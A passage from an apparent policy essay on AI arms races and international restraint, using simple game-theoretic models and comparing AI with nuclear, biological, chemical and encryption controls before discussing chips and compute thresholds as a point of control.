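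The result about the number of teams is a smaller problem for wide distribution than it looks. A clinic that runs a downloaded model isn't trying to build the first superintelligence, so it doesn't count as a team. Wide access adds to the race only if it creates more builders, which published weights may do by giving newcomers a head start. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Merging would make the race safer by putting the technology in fewer hands, but that is hard to reconcile with a promise against domination.

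Their finding that teams take more risks when they know the race is close is a problem for inspections, but the finding assumes that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model, two states may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or drop their precautions if they learn that they are close. The first effect is stronger unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. The paper also cites Albert Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Inspectors could reduce the remaining danger by reporting whether a state had finished its safety tests without revealing how capable its models were.

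There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants, who chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in each round without knowing when the race would end. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

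The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so or if they were behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again. People playing a short game are also in a very different position from a cabinet or a board of directors.

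According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a mathematical study of races between states, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

### When neither side wants to attack

So far, states have broken the promise because they wanted the prize. But two states that both prefer peace can still arm against each other, which political scientists call the security dilemma. No higher authority protects states, so each has to protect itself, and its defences may look to others like preparations for an attack. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), which draws on Robert Jervis's 1978 account, explains that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether other states can tell them apart.

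With AI, a rival first has to work out whether a system is military. General-purpose models have low distinguishability, meaning that outsiders can't easily tell their military use from their civilian use. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers wrote about AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as a sign of American state power.

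With different payoffs, fear alone can lead a state to break the promise. Suppose a lone breaker gets only 2, so that each state would rather keep the promise if the other does. A lone keeper still gets 0. If A thinks B will keep the promise with probability p, then keeping it is worth 3p to A, while breaking it is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A should therefore keep the promise if p is at least 0.5. But if a lone keeper risks conquest, and we put that at −10, A has to be about 92 per cent sure that B will keep the promise, and few governments are that sure of a rival. Threatening to punish B doesn't help much, since B doesn't want to cheat and needs reassurance that A won't either.

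Rivals can find it hard to reassure each other because, as *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns, what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could go to war expecting to win.

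One side might even attack to stop the other from gaining a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues think there are reasons to doubt this. Many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. The danger would be greater if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would add to the danger.

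### If one supplier refuses

An army that wants AI needs only one company to agree to supply it. Suppose each possible supplier refuses military work with probability 0.9, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of suppliers, which is 0.59 for five suppliers and 0.12 for twenty. An army that asks twenty companies therefore has an 88 per cent chance of finding a supplier.

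We can use the same calculation to test the excuse that somebody else will do the work if we don't. In a market of five companies, there is a 66 per cent chance that the other four all refuse, which would make the excuse wrong. With nineteen other companies, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one accepts, which would make it right. Having many AI companies protects customers from a single gatekeeper, but it also makes each company's refusal less likely to stop the work.

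The chance that every company refuses depends heavily on whether they decide independently. If one law binds all of them, or their engineers share the same convictions, they may all refuse together. The chance of that could then be as high as 0.9 for any number of suppliers. But each refusal also makes the contract more attractive to the remaining companies, because the buyer can offer them more money. Suppose twenty companies took turns, with two accepting each contract. Every company would still refuse nine times in ten, but the army would always have a supplier. The chance that all refuse could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.9 for twenty suppliers, and from 0.5 to 0.9 for five.

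In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players tended to follow a rival into unsafe play, and a rival's safe choice made them more likely to switch to safe play. The experiment wasn't about military contracts, but if companies behave similarly, the first few decisions in a market may matter more than the later ones.

The calculation also treats all suppliers as equally good. If the best one refuses, the army may have to accept a weaker model or spend months rebuilding its software. The Pentagon has some protection against this because, as Patell and Guest note, it made awards in 2025 to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

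None of this applies if an army can download an open-weight model that is good enough for the job. When companies refuse to work with it, the army then loses only their technical help and the few months' lead of the best hosted models.

### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

Fewer states would break the promise out of fear if states could prove that they meant to keep it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They want to make a frightened rival less likely to attack first.

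Making a promise is easy, so they look at four kinds of costly signals. These are actions that expose a state to some loss and might therefore show what it intends or change its incentives.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Does it stop a state that plans to cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | Only if the cost is at least as large as the gain from cheating |
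| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A large one-off payment for research on keeping AI within its rules | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Paying for that research every year | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets in the hands of a third party | Only if the cost is at least as large as the gain from cheating |

Sunk costs can't show that a government is restrained, because an aggressive government would accept larger ones. Suppose the United States would lose 10 in a war, and using its advantage to crush a rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid being attacked. An aggressive government would accept up to 110, because peace now also gives it the chance to dominate later. Any sunk cost high enough to deter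 the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail in the same way.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they penalize cheating itself. With these numbers, the United States would have to lose at least 100 by breaking its promise. The rival still wouldn't know which kind of government it faced, but either kind would have a reason to keep the promise.

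Patell and Guest call the main obstacle the power shift problem. A signal has to work even after AI has made the country that sent it far more powerful. A bad reputation hurts a state because others can refuse to trade or ally with it, but a state that dominates everyone may not need trade or allies. A sum that looks like a huge sacrifice today could be trivial after an AI-driven economic boom. The repeated game had the same problem once nobody could punish the winner.

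They also describe a type shift problem, which is that governments change. The rival stays peaceful only if its chance of being crushed later, multiplied by what it would then lose, is no more than what it would lose by fighting now. If it would lose 100 by being crushed and 10 by fighting now, it can tolerate up to a 10 per cent chance of being crushed. Suppose it trusts the current president completely but sees a 5 per cent chance at each of the next three elections that the winner would use the advantage to crush it. The chance that at least one winner would is about 14 per cent, so the rival attacks. The current president may also change once overwhelming power is within reach.

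These results are for the hardest case, in which the rival is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage. In reality it would have doubts. If it saw a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would use it to crush others, the combined risk would be 12.5 per cent. A signal that lowered only the last figure to 30 per cent would reduce the risk to 7.5 per cent, below the point at which the rival attacks. A fairly weak signal can therefore prevent a war if the rival's estimate of the risk is close to the threshold.

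Even if the promise is believable, it covers much less than Leo XIV asks for. A government could keep it and still fight smaller wars with AI. A state that could crush all its rivals but credibly promised not to would still hold power over them, like Pettit's kindly master. Only what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes the threatening act difficult or impossible, would reduce that power. It would have to cover every later AI system and any weapon AI helped invent, and rivals would need proof that no secret system existed.

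### Paying a rival with technology

Sharing AI may help a promise hold. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager (2022) model a race between a leader and a laggard. The laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares some of its other discoveries. They don't need a court or world government to enforce the deal.

Paying the laggard wouldn't work as well as sharing knowledge with it. If the leader pays all at once, the laggard can take the money and go on racing. If the leader pays a little every year, it will stop once the laggard can no longer catch up, and the laggard, expecting this, will refuse the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, so the leader still has a reason to honour the bargain. This is a serious argument against relying only on benefit sharing, since the recipients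 would have no way to respond if it stopped.

When the rewards for winning are high, the deal works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. The laggard also has to be a possible competitor. China could make this deal with the United States, but Kenya couldn't, because nobody would be worried by its threat to race. The shared discoveries may also have military uses.

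### Whether the race is real

Some critics think governments misjudge what they would gain by dropping safety rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects the three assumptions behind dropping them to win the AI race and fixing the problems afterwards: that a lead will last, that rules slow developers down enough to matter, and that getting there first without safeguards makes a country safer. If Abiri is right, a state that drops its precautions gains little or nothing even when its rivals keep theirs, and the temptation in the first game mostly disappears.

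The evidence against lasting leads is fairly good. On a public ranking in which users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Abiri points out that this happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. Users' preferences probably understate the gap on difficult tasks, but open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, also trail the leading models by only a short time.

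A short lead could still be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Nobody knows whether a six-month lead would then shrink or become permanent, and published models can't settle the question because companies have stronger ones they haven't released. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that such rapid improvement would also raise the risk that no human controls the result. In the repeated game, suppose victory is worth 5 a year but may end in a loss of control worth 0 to everyone. If the chance of losing control is above 40 per cent, a patient enough state does better by keeping the promise, provided its rival does too.

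Abiri has a weaker case on whether rules slow developers down. Britain's financial regulator ran a scheme for testing new products under supervision, which cut the time to authorisation by 40 per cent compared with its usual process. The median length of US drug reviews fell from 26.6 to 9.9 months as the system was modernised. These cases show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but neither comparison is with having no rules.

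One of Abiri's own examples supports the opposite conclusion. To show that China also regulates AI, Abiri reports that Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while officials completed a security assessment. That delay is about as long as the leads in question. Countries could avoid this disadvantage by adopting similar rules at the same time, but each would again depend on the others to keep their word.

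The two works on US-China rivalry also differ about China. Abiri sees a milder version of the same race thinking in Beijing, which dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Both may be right, since a country can compete hard in chips and commercial AI without trying to reach superintelligence first. If so, an American sprint to superintelligence could push China into racing for it too.

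Correcting the description of who gains by breaking the promise helps only if governments on both sides believe the correction. In the security dilemma, a state breaks its promise because of what it expects its rival to do, even if that expectation is wrong.

Abiri's argument also applies much better to safety rules than to a ban on military use. A company that skips its tests may gain only a few months and be left with a dangerous product. An army at war can gain a lot from better targeting this month, even if the enemy has the same software by the summer.

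## Comparing AI with nuclear, biological, chemical and encryption technology

Governments have tried before to share a technology widely while keeping it out of war. Their longest attempt has been with nuclear energy, which Leo XIV has compared to AI. Reactors and bombs start from the same materials, and dozens of countries wanted reactors while worrying that their neighbours wanted bombs. Biology, chemistry and encryption are also useful comparisons because, like AI, they are easier to hide or copy than a reactor.

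### The 1946 plan to own the dangerous parts

Five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could have atomic energy without atomic war. Their answer, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the officials who led the work. The consultants started from the obvious idea that countries would renounce the bomb and inspectors would check that they had complied, but gave it up within weeks.

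The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 found that peaceful atomic work and bomb work are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A country could do most of the work for a bomb in the open and call it a power programme. Guarding one large uranium enrichment plant would take about 300 inspectors, who would need to know as much as the plant's own engineers but spend their days on dreary audits. Each country would also suspect the others of hiding something, which would give it a reason to start its own secret programme.

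So they proposed that an international authority own and run everything dangerous, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. Countries could still do research and use radioactive materials in medicine. An inspector who found a country running its own enrichment plant wouldn't have to work out what it was for, because having one would be a clear violation (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

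The plan depended on the physical fact that nobody can make a nuclear explosive without starting from uranium. Barnard and colleagues wrote that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. They also expected that nobody would reproduce the sun's fusion reactions in the foreseeable future, but the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb six years later. Control of uranium would still have worked, because a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off.

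Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman sent to present the plan to the UN, made it tougher. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded that violations be punished swiftly and that no great power be able to veto the punishment. He argued that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for long debates. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working. Delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

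The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with countries banning and destroying the bombs before discussing controls. Neither side would go first, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The plan might have failed even without Baruch's changes. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, doubted that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

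A country that leads in AI would face the same argument about who goes first. One of the Baruch Plan's protections would also be harder to apply to AI. Baruch wanted the international authority to spread its plants and stockpiles around the world so that no host country could seize them all. If an international AI laboratory kept its best model at sites in ten countries, a host that seized one site would have the whole model.

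### Reactors in return for a promise

The United States then tried sharing without international ownership. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that governments give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 but never became the large store of material he described. Countries mostly supplied reactors and fuel to each other directly, in return for promises of peaceful use.

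States turned those promises into a general bargain in 1968, with the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. It has four main parts:

- Under Article I, states that have nuclear weapons promise not to give them to anyone, or to help a state without them to make them.
- Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices".
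- Under Article IV, every member keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others with it promise to do so.
- Under Article VI, every member promises to negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm.

Article III adds inspections of all nuclear material in peaceful use, but only for members without nuclear weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the nearest thing in international law to a promise that a powerful technology will serve everyone and not serve war. But its ban covers only nuclear explosives, so a member may put reactors in its warships, as Australia plans to do with American and British help. The treaty is also unequal, because it counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China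 qualify. India refused to join because of this division. Its complaint fits Pettit's account of domination well, since five governments kept unchecked power over the others.

Article VI was supposed to remedy this, but it has no deadline. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, which is still enough to destroy any country. Members can also leave with three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

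Under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries have gained nuclear electricity more reliably than independence. About 30 countries have nuclear power stations, but only a few enrich uranium on a commercial scale, so most depend on foreign suppliers for fuel. Since 2019 the IAEA has eased this dependence slightly by keeping about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fill one large reactor, for members whose supply fails for reasons such as a political dispute. Governments could keep a similar reserve of computing power for AI, open to any country that a supplier cuts off. It would be far too small to replace normal supply, but it would give hospitals time to find another source.

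### How inspectors count plutonium

Nuclear inspectors need to know how much missing material is enough to cause concern. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during production. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the form of uranium needed for a bomb.

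In June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This stock contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, after which inspectors could no longer check where the material was.

Inspectors take stock of the material at factories that handle plutonium. If a factory starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 800 and ships 790, it should have 110 left. If inspectors measure 104, then 6 are unaccounted for, which is less than a significant quantity but worth explaining. Operators can try to hide a theft by borrowing material from another site for the day of the inspection or by replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, so inspectors also rely on seals, cameras and surprise visits.

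The form of the nuclear material determines how often inspectors need to visit. According to the same glossary, somebody could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, while plutonium in used reactor fuel would take one to three months and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months.

The system is less exact than it appears. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1 per cent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The threshold is also partly political. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, based on different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would need to inspect about twice as often, and its members already underfund it.

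Inspectors also can't find undeclared nuclear material by counting the material a country declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, an NPT member in apparently good standing, had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives it more information and access so that it can judge whether a country's declaration is complete as well as correct.

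A favourable inspection finding can mean little when inspectors see only some of the sites. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA found no diversion of the items under its safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan. All three have nuclear weapons, which they make in places that inspectors don't visit. Similarly, an AI company could truthfully report that nobody had misused its public chatbot while an army ran another copy of the model on a classified network.

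AI has no close equivalent of a stocktake, because copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing afterwards.

### India's test and the suppliers' response

Canada agreed in 1956 to give India a research reactor, known as CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. Like other reactors, CIRUS produced plutonium in its fuel, and India built its own plant to extract it. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS under the Rajasthan desert, and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

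India's description of its nuclear test as peaceful was less absurd at the time than it sounds today. The United States had spent years studying whether nuclear explosions could dig canals and harbours, and Article V of the NPT was meant to give all members the benefits of such uses. India hadn't joined the treaty, and its promise to Canada didn't mention explosions. Article II of the treaty bans every nuclear explosive device, whatever its owner says it is for. People drafting a promise about AI should consider this difference, because the term "peaceful purposes" left India to judge its own purposes, whereas other countries can detect an explosion.

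Seven supplier countries began meeting in London the following year and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They agreed to export listed goods only under safeguards and to show special restraint in exporting technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. These controls made India's route harder to follow, but they also let suppliers decide how much of the peaceful nuclear technology promised in Article IV each buyer would receive. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main rule, largely because the United States wanted a closer partnership with India.

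Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Civilian technology helped several of these countries build them. Pakistan's programme used centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from a European company that enriched uranium for power stations, and North Korea based a reactor on a publicly available British design.

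Nine is still far fewer than people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries by the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and about 180 other countries have kept their promise not to build any. The treaty is only part of the reason. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Nuclear weapons are also expensive and of no use for most of what armies do, so a government can do without them much more easily than it could do without software.

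### Why inspectors can check some technologies and not others

West Germany worried in 1967 that Soviet spies would come in as IAEA inspectors and steal its industrial secrets. It still accepted inspections, partly because they would show Moscow that it wasn't building a bomb. This example comes from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 study of arms control across 24 technologies.

In one account, the prospects for an arms control agreement depend on two features of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian use, and when it is low, they have to look more closely. Integration is how many different things armies and civilians use the technology for, and when it is high, inspectors see much more than the agreement covers. Nuclear technology is low in both, so inspectors have to look closely at a reactor, but they learn almost nothing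 there about the country's other weapons, such as its tanks.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) study the same problem from the perspective of a state deciding whether to let inspectors in. Its rival needs enough access to catch cheating, but if that access also reveals where to bomb or whom to bribe, the rival may prefer using that information to keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always find an agreement that both preferred, however tempting it was to cheat.

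Their most striking case is Iraq after 1991. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but he obstructed the most intrusive inspections because he believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him. The United States took the obstruction as a sign he was hiding weapons, and invaded in 2003.

An invented example shows how the two theories fit together. Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 30 if inspectors catch it. It will keep its promise if the chance of detection is at least 25 per cent, since 0.75 × 10 = 0.25 × 30. If a visit to the right site always exposes the cheating, inspectors need to visit a quarter of the sites. If military and civilian work look so similar that a visit exposes it only half the time, they need to visit half of the sites. Suppose also that the state can safely open all its sites if the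 technology has few uses, but only 40 per cent of them if it has many.

| Technology | Sites inspectors must see | Sites the state can safely open | Likely result | Examples from Vaynman and Volpe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | 25% | 100% | Agreement, sometimes without inspectors | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart, few uses | 50% | 100% | Agreement with intrusive inspections | Nuclear technology |
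| Easy to tell apart, many uses | 25% | 40% | Agreement with limited inspections | Warships, tanks, aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart, many uses | 50% | 40% | No agreement that anyone can check | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 |

The best evidence for the theory comes from technologies that moved from one row to another. In the 1960s the Soviet Union launched space rockets and nuclear missiles from similar pads. The United States proposed freezing missile numbers in 1964 but insisted on inspecting both kinds of site, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown much larger, so American analysts could tell them apart in satellite pictures. The two countries then agreed on limits without inspectors on the ground.

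By contrast, three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. As spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, it became hard to tell a repair vehicle from one that could destroy a satellite. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States refused.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the last row, which they call the "dead zone", and expect attempts to control it to face "insurmountable" obstacles. An inspector would need to look inside a military AI system to know what it does, and could then learn what else the army uses the same software for. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of what AI they possess. Other states can observe the effects of its use, but can respond only after the damage is done.

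"Insurmountable" is too strong for the evidence. The dead zone contains only five cases, and Vaynman and Volpe classified each one themselves. Their study also leaves out technologies, such as microprocessors, that only improve other weapons, as much military AI does. If missiles could become easier to tell apart in under ten years, parts of AI might too. For instance, an army could agree to keep software that controls weapons on separate computers, so inspectors could examine it without seeing the army's other software.

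### A biological ban without inspectors

One of the five dead-zone technologies did get a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but lets members work with germs for peaceful purposes.

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and broke it almost at once. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a weapons organisation disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. Tens of thousands of people across the Soviet programme worked on weapons made from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

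Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat and later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans had a secret biological weapons programme as well. The United States had given up its programme in 1969. Without inspectors, neither government could show the other that it was keeping its word.

Members tried to add inspections in the 1990s. The United States ended the negotiations in 2001, arguing that the proposed visits wouldn't catch cheats but would endanger its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets. This almost exactly matches the last row of the table. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same tanks, the germs multiply from a tiny sample, and a good inspector would learn a lot about the legitimate business.

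A treaty against military AI could fail in the same way if it had no inspectors, with a civilian research institute as the front. The American government gave up biological weapons partly because its generals saw little use for them, and few generals think that about AI, so an AI treaty might fail faster.

Still, the convention has had some value. No government today openly defends having biological weapons, and the Soviet Union had to spend heavily to hide its own. The convention also gave defectors a violation to report.

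### Banning chemicals by their purpose

Chlorine makes drinking water safe, but armies have also used it to kill people. A treaty that banned it would do far more harm than good. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and has 193 members, therefore bans chemicals by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a purpose the treaty permits, such as industry, farming or medicine, and keeps only types and amounts that fit that purpose. A waterworks can store tanks of chlorine, but an army unit that loads it into barrels to drop from helicopters breaks the treaty.

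Because inspectors can't verify a country's intentions, the treaty also lists specific chemicals. The strictest list includes nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use. A country may hold no more than a tonne of the chemicals on that list in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Other lists cover chemicals with both civilian and military uses, and factories that handle more than a set amount must report it. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit some of these factories. Vaynman and Volpe note that the chemical industry pressed for limits on these visits, and companies may cover equipment that would reveal trade secrets.

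This combination has worked fairly well. By July 2023, members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The purpose rule has also covered newly invented chemicals. When Russian agents poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, they used a Novichok nerve agent that wasn't on any list, but poisoning someone with it was still a violation. Members added Novichok agents to the strictest list the next year.

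The treaty has been much weaker at stopping a government willing to break it. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later found that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. When a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed Syria for an attack in 2017, Russia used its Security Council veto to end the investigation's mandate. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto to prevent this kind of obstruction.

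A ban by purpose would let clinics keep AI models that an army could also use. But it would need something like the lists. Negotiators could require states to declare items such as software that passes a model's output directly to a weapon, or collections of images for training models to recognise warships. Such software and images have far fewer innocent uses than the models, but they are much easier to hide than a chemical plant.

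### Encryption, where the controls gave way

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. Until the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes. American companies that sold web browsers abroad had to weaken the browsers' encryption, typically to 40-bit keys, while Americans could have 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by using about 250 computers to try possible keys.

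The controls had already started to fail by then. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. His supporters printed the program's source code as a book, which they could export legally, and people in Europe scanned it back into computers. American courts began to treat published code as speech. Companies complained that foreign competitors were selling strong encryption products that they were not allowed to sell, and online shopping needed encryption that worked. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

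Officials had also offered a compromise, the Clipper chip, announced in 1993. It would have given everyone strong encryption while government agencies held a spare key to each device, but almost nobody wanted it. Customers who use AI hosted by a foreign company accept a similar arrangement, since the company can read what they send.

The weak export versions of encryption software did harm long after the export rules ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported them, and that an attacker could trick a modern browser into using one. Requiring weakened AI for foreigners might cause similar lasting problems.

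Buying from a trusted supplier wasn't safe either. For decades, more than 100 governments used cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought in 1970. The machines were rigged so that the two agencies could read the messages. If the code had been published, customers could at least have had someone examine it.

Published AI models are much like encryption software. Both are files that anyone can copy and nobody can recall, and foreign competitors offer them when Americans don't. But encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, and its wide availability has made banking and private conversation safer for billions of people, while making some work harder for police and spies. A model that can find flaws in software helps its user defend their own systems, but also attack other people's. One person could also write PGP at home,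 whereas training a leading AI model takes a large company, so many fewer people would have to stop publishing.

### How AI scores

The table scores five conditions that made restraint easier in these cases. A score of 2 means the condition clearly holds, 1 that it partly holds, and 0 that it holds barely or not at all. AI has two columns because building a leading model is very different from running a published one.

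| Condition | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Encryption | Training a leading AI model | Running a published AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It needs a scarce physical ingredient | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Inspectors can tell peaceful from military work | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspectors would learn little else | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It is hard to copy | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
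| Armies can do without it | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The totals are only a rough guide. Anyone choosing the conditions today already knows how the four older cases turned out, so the scores' fit with those outcomes is unsurprising. Weighting the conditions equally is also arbitrary.

The individual rows are more useful than the totals. Training a leading model gets the same total as biological weapons, but for nearly opposite reasons. Biological weapons were easy to make but armies didn't much want them, while leading AI models are hard to make and armies want them very much. The ban on biological weapons relied partly on armies losing interest, so it is a poor precedent for AI. Controlling a scarce ingredient looks more promising, but only for training. Once a model is public, AI matches encryption on every row.

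### Whether chips can stand in for uranium

Critics of the nuclear comparison say that AI is software, which doesn't require a scarce material like uranium. Anyone can copy a program, and the knowledge of how to write one spreads through papers and people who change jobs. Barnard and colleagues saw a similar difficulty for their own plan for nuclear control, which they thought would be far harder if bombs could be made from clay.

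Belfield replies that advanced chips can serve as a point of control for AI, as uranium does for nuclear technology, at least for the largest models. Chips are physical, expensive and countable, and many steps in making them involve even fewer companies than nuclear equipment does. Each type of equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. He therefore argues for AI versions of the IAEA and the NPT.

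The reply works well for training. Several governments have given extra scrutiny to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second but in practice achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. Over 90 days it would do about 3 × 10²¹, so reaching the threshold in that time would take about 32,000 chips. They would fill a large data centre that uses as much electricity as a town and is at least as hard to hide as a nuclear reactor.

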